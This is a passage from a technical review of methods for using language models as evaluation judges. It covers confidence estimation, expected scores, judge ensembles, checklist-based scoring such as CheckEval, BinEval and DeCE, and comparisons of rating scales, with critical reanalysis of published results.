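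Simulated annotators is an earlier method by Jung, Brahman and Choi. The prompt shows the judge five preferences from one annotator, then five from another, and so on for five annotators. The confidence is the average probability, across the five, of the verdict the judge favours. The idea is that a verdict is more reliable if it stays the same when the annotator's preferences change. The method helped most on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and hardly at all on chatbot conversations.

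Jin and colleagues instead train a small neural network to turn the judge's probabilities into a confidence score. The training data are about 3,000 examples per dataset, paired so that humans shared the judge's verdict on one and rejected it on the other. With C for confidence and γ for a required margin, the network makes an error whenever

$$C(\text{shared}) < C(\text{rejected}) + \gamma$$

A wide margin γ forces a clearer separation but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts γ during training. Training with the ordinary loss raised the average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 over simulated annotators, and the adaptive margin added about 0.04 more.

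This is a real improvement, but an AUROC of 0.72 still means that a rejected verdict gets the higher confidence in more than a quarter of such pairs. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because people disagree with each other too. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the network needs the judge's probabilities under every selection of example preferences from each annotator. Five examples from each of five annotators give 155 selections, so scoring one new verdict takes 155 runs of the judge.

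The same study tested whether confidence can be used to guarantee users that humans would agree with the system's verdicts at least 85% of the time. A weak judge goes first, and cases where its confidence is too low go to a stronger one. If the confidence of the third and last judge is also too low, the system gives no verdict. Jin and colleagues set the confidence thresholds on 500 labelled examples, using a statistical test meant to reach the 85% target in at least 90% of trials, and repeated this on 1,000 random splits of the data.

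Accepting every verdict that GPT-4 gave with at least 85% confidence never met the target on two of the datasets, and met it in at most 36% of trials on the other two. With the trained estimator and the better of two sets of judges, the system met the target in 95%, 93%, 79% and 52% of trials on the four datasets, so it reached the intended rate on only two. It gave a verdict on only 37% to 56% of the cases. The statistical test assumes that raising the threshold always lowers the share of rejected verdicts, but confidence scores don't reliably behave that way.

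### Scores that keep the judge's doubt

The results so far concern how well a judge's confidence predicts which verdicts are right. A judge's probabilities can also improve the score itself. A judge that prints a 4 has usually given some probability to 3 and 5 as well, which the printed score leaves out. G-EVAL's expected score includes these probabilities by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability.

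| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Reply B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

The expected score for reply A is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.35. The printed scores tie, but the expected scores show that the rest of the judge's probability leaned toward higher scores for A and lower scores for B.

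This can work even if the probabilities are overconfident, because only the order of the expected scores has to be right. If the judge gave the 4 a probability of 0.88 in both cases and split the rest as 0.02 and 0.10, the expected scores would be 4.08 and 3.92, and A would still come first.

Computing the expected score from the judge's token probabilities also removes sampling noise. If the judge prints a score without reasoning first, the average of many scores sampled at temperature 1 approaches the expected score, so one call can replace many. If the judge does reason first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

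*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared printed and expected scores for small open models on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translation and general helpfulness. Expected scores correlated better with human scores in most valid runs across 30 combinations of dataset and model and five score ranges. The comparison left out runs where a correlation couldn't be calculated, for example because a judge gave every output the same score. This probably helped the printed scores, which are more likely than expected scores to be identical.

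Liu, James and colleagues mainly studied a way to combine six such judges. They trained a small network on human scores to set each judge's weight for each output, and they varied the network's inputs.

| Input from each judge | Average rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Printed score only | 0.26 |
| Expected score only | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.37 |
| All probabilities and summaries of them | 0.38 |

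The printed and expected scores together recover nearly all of the benefit. The full probabilities added little in this test. They can add something in principle, because the expected score is the same whether a judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 or puts it all on 2.

JudgeMoE raises each judge's probability to the power of that judge's weight and multiplies the results. This favors scores the judges agree on, but it also lets a single judge nearly rule out a score by giving it a low probability. Suppose one judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.70 and a 3 the remaining 0.30, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.99. A plain average gives the 4 a probability of 0.355, but multiplying with equal weights gives it only 0.13. This may explain the poor result on translations scored from 1 to 5, where the combined judges had a correlation of 0.04 with human scores, compared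 with 0.14 for the best single judge. Keeping only two of the six judges and retraining raised the combined correlation to 0.16.

On the ten original test conditions, JudgeMoE averaged 0.38, compared with 0.30 for the same six judges with equal weights and 0.34 for the best single judge in each condition. The gain over the best single judge could have been chance, although it remained when six more conditions were added. The gain is small partly because the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78.

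A larger judge was usually a better choice than the small judges combined. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B each beat the combination in three of four conditions, and by the study's estimate, the six small judges need about 1.4 times as much computation as DeepSeek.

### Finer signals from inside the model

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) explain that expected scores help partly because printed scores are often tied. They had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. A single rating matched the judge's most common rating for that answer about 70% to 80% of the time for the most consistent judges, and 40% to 50% for the least consistent. On pairs where GPT-4 preferred one answer, the judges gave both answers the same score 42% to 69% of the time on a 5-point scale, and 23% to 48% on a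 10-point scale.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried three ways to get a finer score. The first is the expected score, and the second is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good. The third is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it gives its rating. The table shows how often each method ranked the better of two answers higher, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the printed scores broken at random.

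| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

For the first three judges, expected scores were 4 to 6 points more accurate than printed scores. But they were no better at predicting the rating of a single answer, since both kinds of score had a correlation of about 0.6 with reference ratings by people or GPT-4. The expected score therefore helps to separate answers that are close in quality, but not to decide how good an answer is.

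The probability of "yes" was less useful because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1. This suggests that using the probability of each yes/no answer may not make a checklist's scores much finer.

Results from two judges show that output probabilities can't be used without checking them. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, didn't follow the new prompts at all. For Qwen3 14B, the expected score was worse than the printed one, and its correlation with a reference ranking was negative when the task was to rank 22 answers to the same prompt. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but there may be a simpler cause. Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so a calculation that reads only the first token can mistake a 10 for a 1.

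The probe worked for both judges. It needs training data, but not necessarily human labels. Probes trained on pairs in which a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model wrote the other did about as well as probes trained on GPT-4's preferences. The probe also needs access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

### All the judges or only the best ones

A developer with several judges and some labelled data can either drop the weak judges or keep them all and correct for their errors. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves that with perfect knowledge of how the judges behave, an extra judge never makes the combined probabilities worse. Even a judge that is right on only 30% of two-way choices is as informative as one that is right on 70%, provided the developer knows to reverse its verdicts.

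Li tested this on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges each. Li used half of the pairs to estimate each judge's accuracy, combine the verdicts into one probability, and fit a three-parameter curve that recalibrates that probability, then tested the result on the other half. The measure is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

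| JudgeBench | Accuracy before calibration | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 judges | 73.9% | 1.22 | 0.016 |
| Best 5 | 79.3% | 0.59 | 0.019 |
| Best 3 | 80.3% | 0.50 | 0.019 |

Before calibration, keeping only the best judges was clearly better. After calibration, the full panel had the lower log loss, here and in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the four benchmarks, the exception being the comparison with the best ten judges on LLMBar. According to Li, about 30 labelled pairs are enough for this reversal to appear, as long as the judges' outputs are readable and the added judges contribute something new.

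But the calibrated numbers are too good to believe. A log loss of 0.016 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right answer, on a benchmark where the same judges' combined verdicts were right 74% of the time. In another of Li's tests, a plain majority vote's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.4% to 100% after calibration. Calibration here only converts the share of votes into another number. If 60% of the judges prefer the first answer in two different pairs, and the first answer is right in only one of them, no conversion can get both right.

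The most likely explanation is that the data coded the right answer as 1 in every pair, so a calibration curve could reach 100% accuracy by learning to predict 1 regardless of the judges' outputs. This would also explain why, with no restraint on the curve, the log loss fell to 0.001, the lowest value the calculation allowed. Li attributes the low loss to overfitting, but an overfitted curve should do badly on new pairs, and this loss was measured on pairs held back for testing. If the coding does explain these results, the calibrated comparison doesn't show which panel gives better probabilities.

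That leaves the theory, which assumes perfect knowledge, and the results before calibration, which favour dropping weak judges. The JudgeMoE experiments also somewhat support dropping them. When Liu, James and colleagues used labelled data to choose the best fixed subset of their six judges, the subset contained 3.4 judges on average.

### Confidence and rank fusion

None of the three kinds of confidence can be trusted as is. With labels to set a threshold or train an estimator, a developer can use stated confidence and output probability to decide which verdicts a person should check. Agreement across runs is the least promising kind for strong judges, because their verdicts rarely change between runs. Expected scores can improve a ranking without labels, but they failed with Qwen3 14B, so a developer should test them on a few known pairs first.

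None of these five studies compares confidence with rank fusion. In the closest test, weighting judges' votes by stated confidence was no more accurate than counting them equally, but that test combined votes on one pair rather than rankings on several criteria. A developer could also use confidence and rank fusion together, by ranking the candidates on each criterion by expected score and then fusing the rankings. This would help because rank fusion handles ties poorly and expected scores break them.

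## Comparisons with human ratings: checklists against holistic scores

Summaries and conversations usually have no correct answer to check a judge against, so researchers compare the judge's scores with human ratings. Researchers who propose a checklist method typically run it and an existing rating prompt on the same texts, then report which scores correlate better with the human ones.

These experiments tend to favour the checklist, because researchers write its detailed questions for the task but often compare it with a short holistic prompt that someone else wrote for a different model. If the checklist wins, the result shows that the method as a whole tracks human ratings better than that prompt. It doesn't show which part of the method helped, or whether the checklist would still win against a baseline with equally detailed instructions.

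### How CheckEval builds its checklist

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, tested a checklist method with 12 judges. The method has five steps, with the numbers here for news summaries:

1. People divide each quality into sub-dimensions. Fluency, for example, becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Language models did this step badly, sometimes confusing coherence with fluency.
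2. People write seed questions for the sub-dimensions, 15 in all. A "yes" always means better quality.
3. GPT-4o expands the list to 122 questions. Some cover other aspects of the same quality, and others are more detailed versions of a seed. A question about spelling leads to one about the spelling of proper nouns, for example.
4. GPT-4o removes questions that overlap or belong to another quality, which leaves 113, or between 23 and 35 per quality.
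5. The judge answers the questions, and the score for each quality is the share of "yes" answers.

Most of the benefit came from the human-written questions. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.48 with the full method and 0.46 without the expansion, which added roughly a hundred questions. This small difference fits the theory that averaging helps little when questions share their errors. Removing the filter did not change the rounded figure. Fitting weights to a fifth of the human ratings improved the result for only two of the 12 judges.

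Lee and colleagues put several CheckEval questions in each prompt to save money. In a pilot, asking them one at a time made no noticeable difference to performance. But Sunkavalli's essay audit found that separate calls roughly halved the halo effect. These results can both be true because Sunkavalli's sub-scores covered different traits, while the questions in one CheckEval prompt all concern the same quality, so a general impression that carries over from one answer to another does less harm.

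### Twelve judges, two sets of human ratings

The main test used two public datasets. SummEval contains 1,600 news summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains chatbot replies with ratings for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness.

The main baseline was the G-Eval prompt, which asks for one holistic rating of each quality, such as coherence. The checklist method instead asks roughly two dozen yes/no questions about each quality. Neither method asks for a single score for the whole text. The table gives Spearman's rho with the human ratings, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset.

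| Judge | SummEval, one rating | SummEval, checklist | Topical-Chat, one rating | Topical-Chat, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

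The checklist raised the average on both datasets, but some judges gained much more than others. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Small accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain on SummEval. The median gain there was about 0.05, and the judges that were already good at rating gained the least.

GPT-4o's low baseline score looks like a fault in the test. With the same rating prompt, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 on SummEval, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. On one set of summaries labelled for factual errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 and GPT-4o scored 0.06. Lee and colleagues limited the rating prompt's output to 20 tokens, which may have cut off replies that began with a comment instead of a number. If so, much of GPT-4o's rise from 0.32 to 0.50 reflects a faulty baseline.

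The baseline also left out G-Eval's expected score. Lee and colleagues used one printed rating at temperature 0, which can take far fewer values than a share of 23 or more checklist answers. They tested averaging three sampled ratings only on Topical-Chat with Mistral-Large, the judge whose ratings were already the best, and it changed almost nothing.

A better rating prompt nearly matched the checklist when Mistral-Large was the judge. SEEval, which asks for a short explanation before the rating, reached 0.54 on SummEval and 0.64 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.55 and 0.65 for the checklist.

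The clearest benefit of checklists is that the choice of judge matters less. The standard deviation of the 12 judges' correlations with human ratings fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on SummEval and from 0.14 to 0.06 on Topical-Chat. For someone who can only use a small judge, or who doesn't know which judge is good at a task, this may matter more than the rise in the average correlation.

### Do the judges agree with each other?

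Lee and colleagues emphasize agreement between judges more, and report that it rose by 0.45 on average. Across all 12 judges, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat.

The alphas for the rating prompt are almost certainly wrong. For yes/no labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa have nearly the same formula, so they should be nearly equal on a large sample, as they are for the checklist. But groundedness was also a yes/no label under the rating prompt, and there the three large open models have an alpha of 0.003 and a kappa of 0.73. Each model also had a correlation of about 0.62 with the human labels, which would be very strange if the models didn't agree with each other at all.

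The 0.45 figure matches the average rise in alpha across the two datasets and six overlapping groups of judges. Over the same datasets and groups, kappa rose by an average of 0.23.

Even the kappas aren't directly comparable, because exact agreement is harder on five levels than on two. To address this, Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to yes/no in an appendix. The table gives the kappas when the middle rating counts as a yes.

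| | Ratings | Ratings converted to yes/no | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 12 judges | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SummEval, top three | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Topical-Chat, all 12 judges | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat, top three | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

(The top three are the judges that correlated best with humans under each method.)

The paper concludes that a large gap remains in every group of judges. That is true for SummEval, although the conversion closes more than half of the gap for the top three judges. On Topical-Chat, the gap is small for all 12 judges together and disappears for the top three and for the three smallest models.

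Even after the conversion, the checklist's kappa measures agreement on individual questions, and the figures appear to pool the answers to different questions. Pooling can raise kappa even when judges agree no more often than chance predicts on each question. Suppose two judges, independently of each other, answer "yes" to an easy question 90% of the time and to a hard one 10% of the time. They agree on 82% of the answers to each question, as chance predicts. But half of the pooled answers are "yes", so chance agreement for the pool is only 50%, and kappa is 0.64. A fairer test would compare how closely the judges' final scores for each text agree under the two methods.

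On relevance, agreement among the 12 judges rose from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.76, but their average correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.45. The three large open models reached a kappa of 0.88 on the relevance questions. Three people who answered the same questions for 100 of the summaries reached only 0.53, probably because the models share tendencies that the people don't.

The checklist questions themselves account for some of the remaining gap with the human ratings. Three people filled in the whole checklist for 20 summaries, and their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original 1-to-5 ratings. Lee and colleagues chose the 20 summaries to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise a correlation. So even a judge that answered every question exactly as a person would might fall well short of reproducing the ratings.

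### BinEval: questions from the task prompt

With CheckEval, people have to write new seed questions for each task. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a method called BinEval. A language model turns the task's instructions into a list of explicit requirements, then breaks each requirement into yes/no questions and groups the questions by the quality they measure. The instructions for doing this are the same for every task. The judge answers each question independently, and the score is again the share of "yes" answers.

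With Claude as the judge, BinEval had an average Spearman's rho of 0.563 on SummEval. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, it had the best correlations on coherence, consistency and fluency, with the largest gain on consistency. G-Eval with GPT-4 did better on relevance. Because the two methods used different judges, neither the wins nor the loss can be attributed to the questions alone. NotesByLex also reports that BinEval beat the rating prompt when it used gpt-oss, a weaker open model, which is some evidence that the gains don't all come from Claude.

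Cho and colleagues describe their results on factual consistency as especially strong. They base this on QAGS, a set of news summaries with human labels for factual errors. BinEval's average Pearson correlation was 0.604, narrowly ahead of G-Eval with GPT-4. In the CheckEval experiments on QAGS, Mistral-Large scored 0.668 with a checklist, but the small Gemma 2 9B scored 0.607 with a single rating. The two studies may have processed the data differently, so small differences between their scores mean little. Still, a good single rating seems to do about as well as BinEval on this task.

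The yes/no answers can also show which instructions to improve. When a model revised the evaluation prompt using the questions it had answered differently from human raters, the correlation for fluency rose by 0.119. A version that used a stronger model's answers in place of human ratings raised the correlation for consistency by 0.136. Neither version improved the correlation for relevance.

### Concrete and broad qualities

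NotesByLex suggests that, in general, concrete qualities such as factual consistency break down well into yes/no questions but broad ones such as relevance don't, which would explain these results. This is plausible because someone can check a date or a name without considering the rest of a summary, while relevance depends on which points matter most in the whole article.

The CheckEval results for individual qualities don't support it, however. The table averages Spearman's rho over the 12 judges.

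| Quality | One rating | Checklist | Judges that did better with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 |
| Dialogue: engagingness | 0.52 | 0.66 | 10 of 12 |
| Dialogue: naturalness | 0.45 | 0.56 | 11 of 12 |
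| Dialogue: coherence | 0.46 | 0.50 | 6 of 12 |
| Dialogue: groundedness | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6 of 12 |

Relevance fits the explanation, but few of the other qualities do. Engagingness and naturalness both improved a lot, although they are very broad. Factual consistency and groundedness are the most concrete of the eight, but consistency got worse for seven of the 12 judges, and the average for groundedness hardly changed.

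The choice of questions explains some of this better. In Topical-Chat, a reply is grounded if it uses a fact supplied with the conversation. The human raters and the judges under the rating prompt both answered this as a single yes/no question. CheckEval replaced it with 26 questions developed from seed questions on other matters, such as whether the reply addresses the previous message and whether it contradicts anything said earlier. The three large open models all did worse as a result. For relevance, two of the five seed questions are about whether the summary uses the article's terminology and key phrases, which rewards copying words as well as selecting the right content.

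Human raters don't always follow the written definition either. Lee and colleagues noticed that SummEval defines fluency by errors in grammar and formatting, but its raters often cared more about how easy the text was to read. This may be why the checklist did worse than the ratings on fluency among poor summaries. Among the better summaries, the checklist did much better, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.16.

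A quality that sounds concrete, such as factual consistency, can also be hard to judge. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two human reviewers and an LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, assessed 100 answers to public health questions. On factual consistency, the reviewers had a kappa of 0.46 with each other, but the judge's kappa was 0.06 with one reviewer and 0.17 with the other. The sample is small, and the confidence intervals for both of the judge's figures include zero. A health answer can contain many claims, so judging its factual consistency may require many separate checks. The study didn't test whether listing those checks separately would help.

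### Legal answers checked against a reference

A checklist can fit each question much more closely when an expert has written a model answer. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Pointwise Scores* on 224 questions about US law. Legal editors wrote a reference answer to each question, separating the information an answer must contain from helpful supporting material.

Their method, DeCE, produces two scores. For recall, the judge turns the required information into a list of criteria and checks how many the answer meets. For precision, it splits the answer into separate claims and legal authorities, and checks how many the reference supports. In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, an answer met three of four criteria, for a recall of 0.75, and the reference supported four of its six elements, for a precision of 0.67. The measure F2 combines the two scores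 and gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

For the Minnesota answer, this gives 0.73.

Yu and colleagues compared several methods with the judgments of four legal experts, who assessed five models' answers to 20 of the questions. All the LLM-based methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Method | Pearson correlation with experts' F2 |
|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 |
| GPTScore, precision and recall | 0.48 |
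| G-Eval, precision and recall | 0.42 |
| RAGChecker, claim by claim | 0.38 |
| Single score from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.78 and 0.35 is too large to be due to chance, and the single-score judge was reasonably well equipped. It had the reference answer and a written rubric, and it reasoned before giving its score.

But the test suited DeCE in other ways. The experts marked precision and recall too, so the target was a combination of the two things that DeCE measures. A single score for overall quality could be sensible and still correlate less well with that target. The experts had also given single scores to all 224 of GPT-4o's answers, and those scores would be a more natural target for the single-score judge. Yu and colleagues say they chose F2, which gives more weight to recall than to precision, partly because DeCE's recall matched the experts better than its precision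 did (0.80 compared with 0.69). Only one expert marked each answer, so nobody knows how well two experts would have agreed.

Like DeCE, RAGChecker splits answers into claims and measures precision and recall, but it did little better than the single score, so splitting the judgment was not enough by itself. The main difference is that DeCE takes its criteria from what lawyers marked as essential, while RAGChecker gives all claims equal weight.

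A reference answer also makes it easier to write a complete checklist. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the model extracted. They changed 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added only 2.0%. In the work by Qian, Chen and colleagues, language models that wrote checklists without a reference answer covered only about half of the experts' criteria. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people who review a list may overlook gaps they would have filled if they had written it themselves.

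A legal question can have several valid authorities, and the reference answer may cite only some of them. DeCE then counts correct citations to the others as unsupported. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall near 1 but a median precision of only about 0.42.

### Relevance in search

Search researchers label passages as more or less relevant to a query, then use the labels to rank search systems. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) had a judge grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria in separate calls: how exactly it answers the query, how much of it is about the query, whether it is on the same topic, and whether it gives useful context. In a fifth call, the judge saw the passage and the four grades and chose a final label from 0 to 3, so the combining step is still holistic, as in DecompEval.

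The resulting ranking of search systems was almost identical to the one from human labels. With the small Llama 3 8B as the judge, Spearman's rho was 0.992, the highest in a public competition called LLMJudge. But the method in fifteenth place scored 0.983, so nearly any reasonable method ranked the systems well. In a later analysis, topicality alone did as well as all four criteria together (both 0.994). When one criterion is enough, the extra calls are unnecessary, and with this judge the full method took more than five times as long as a standard single prompt.

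The judge's individual labels agreed with people's much less closely than its ranking of systems did. Only 39% matched the human label exactly, and when the two differed by at least two levels, the judge was too lenient 92% of the time. Of the 1,994 passages that people marked as irrelevant, the judge gave 771 a 0 and 814 a 2 or a 3. The ranking can still be accurate if this leniency raises every system's score by a similar amount. A correlation of 0.99 between rankings of systems therefore can't be compared with CheckEval's 0.55, which measures agreement on individual texts.

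Even the ranking of systems depended on how the labels were used. On a 2019 dataset, the correlation was 0.97 when systems were ranked by a standard measure of their top ten results, but only 0.35 with a measure that takes account of every relevant passage. Replacing the fifth call with a sum of the four grades, converted to a label with fixed cutoffs, raised the 0.35 to 0.67. An earlier prompt that just asks for a yes or no on relevance scored 0.75.

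## Scale experiments: pass/fail, three levels or more

A checklist usually has more questions than a rating, and each question has fewer possible answers. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a Google study, reports that raters agreed more closely on yes/no questions than on ratings and needed about half the time. But the researchers had also replaced a few broad questions with many precise ones, so the yes/no format may not explain the improvement. Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the number of answers allowed for a single criterion.

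### Merging three levels into two

For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, then collected reports on each task from three commercial research agents. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. Nine experts supplied the human verdicts.

The measure of agreement is macro F1. For the verdict "satisfied", precision P is the share of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the experts shared, and recall R is the share of the experts' "satisfied" verdicts that the judge also gave. They combine into

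$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 averages this figure over all possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The judges scored 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with pass/fail. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

However, Sharma and colleagues produced the pass/fail verdicts by relabelling every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", without asking the judges a pass/fail question. A judge and an expert who had disagreed about which of the two labels applied therefore now agreed. Random verdicts given at the same rates as the experts' would also score higher, with a macro F1 of 0.50 on two levels compared with 0.33 on three.

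An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how much relabelling can do.

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: satisfied | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Expert: partial | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert: not satisfied | 6 | 5 | 16 |

If "partial" counts as a fail, nine of the 34 disagreements disappear.

| Measure | Three levels | Partial counted as a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 66% | 75% |
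| Macro F1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.55 | 0.49 |

This reproduces the published gap in macro F1 with no change to the verdicts. Macro F1 penalizes the three-level scale because "partial" has an F1 of only 0.26 here but makes up a third of the average. The last row uses a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, counting a one-level disagreement a quarter as much as a two-level one. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) recommends this measure for exam marks, and the three-level scale does better on it.

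The claim about discriminative power also has little evidence to support it. The three agents scored 67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6% with partial credit and 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7% without it. Their order is the same either way, so results from these three systems can't show which scale is better at telling systems apart.

The wording probably caused some of the ambiguity. The judges' prompt defined "partially satisfied" once for all 2,593 criteria, as having some elements that are incomplete, lack depth or leave out important aspects. That definition suits a criterion about drawing several studies together better than one about naming a particular law. When the criteria included short examples of what would count, macro F1 was 2.5 to 3.6 points higher with three levels and 1.2 to 2.8 points higher with pass/fail.

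Expanding each criterion to about 100 words with a language model lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points, roughly as much as the whole gap between the two scales. The experts had presumably used the original criteria, so the judge may have been assessing something different from what they assessed.

### What the middle verdict contains

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also found that most disagreements involve partial credit. Six judges gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 to AI agents' plans for which software tools to use and in what order. At least one judge gave a 0.5 in about 95% of the disagreements, both for the most similar pair of judges and for the least similar pair.

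Even so, Verma and colleagues recommend keeping the middle level, because removing it changed their ranking of the judges almost completely (rho 0.03). This isn't good evidence either, because they converted each 0.5 to whichever of 0 and 1 was closer to the score a program gave the same plan. The conversion therefore always favored the judge, and the two judges that gave the most 0.5s moved to the top of the ranking.

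Their published counts allow a fairer calculation. The most similar pair of judges had a kappa of 0.61 on three levels. Counting every 0.5 as a fail would raise it to about 0.67, but counting it as a pass would lower kappa to about 0.47. The judges would then pass nearly everything, so chance agreement would be very high. Whether pass/fail improves agreement can depend on where the pass line falls.

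Judges can agree well with people on a three-level scale. In *ParaRecover* (2026), a judge's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 on 13 qualities exactly matched human scores 81% of the time. The average error implies that about a quarter of the mismatches were off by a full point. But the researchers had repeatedly revised the judge's prompts to fit human labels, and the 81% is not corrected for chance agreement.

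Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on four graded criteria. It gave exactly the human score 44% of the time and came within one level 87% of the time. It also tended to avoid the middle levels, which suggests that a shorter scale might have lost little. On factual criteria, it matched the human score 87% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding that pass/fail is the better default, because the graded criteria covered different and possibly harder qualities.

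A yes/no format doesn't guarantee that people will agree, either. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that, for student answers in economics, Krippendorff's alpha between human raters was 0.68 on a formal yes/no check but only 0.17 on a yes/no question about the argumentation. Two graded criteria, coherence and the number of arguments, were in between, at 0.30 and 0.31.

### People and models on three score ranges

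In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

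The second term in the denominator is the difference in severity between raters, and the third is their remaining disagreement about particular items. If people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.77 because the model scores every answer one point higher than people do.

The table gives the ICC between the average human score and the average model score. The last column gives the average difference between these scores on the 0–5 scale, as a share of the range.

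| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | Average difference, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 10% |
| Toxicity | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 10% |
| News summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 10% |
| Truthfulness | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 16% |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 9% |
| All 150 items | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 11% |

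The 0–5 range came first overall and on four of the six tasks, but its lead over 0–100 was tiny. With 150 items, an ICC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89, although the differences between ranges are somewhat more certain than this interval implies because the ranges were compared on the same items. The best range also varied by model, as in the calibration studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B agreed with people slightly better on 0–100.

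The task mattered much more than the range. MT-Bench had the lowest ICC on the 0–5 scale but also the smallest average difference between people and models. This can happen when most answers are similar in quality, because even small errors are then large compared with the real differences between answers. On MT-Bench and the news summaries, the models disagreed with each other much more than people did, even after adjusting for the smaller number of models.

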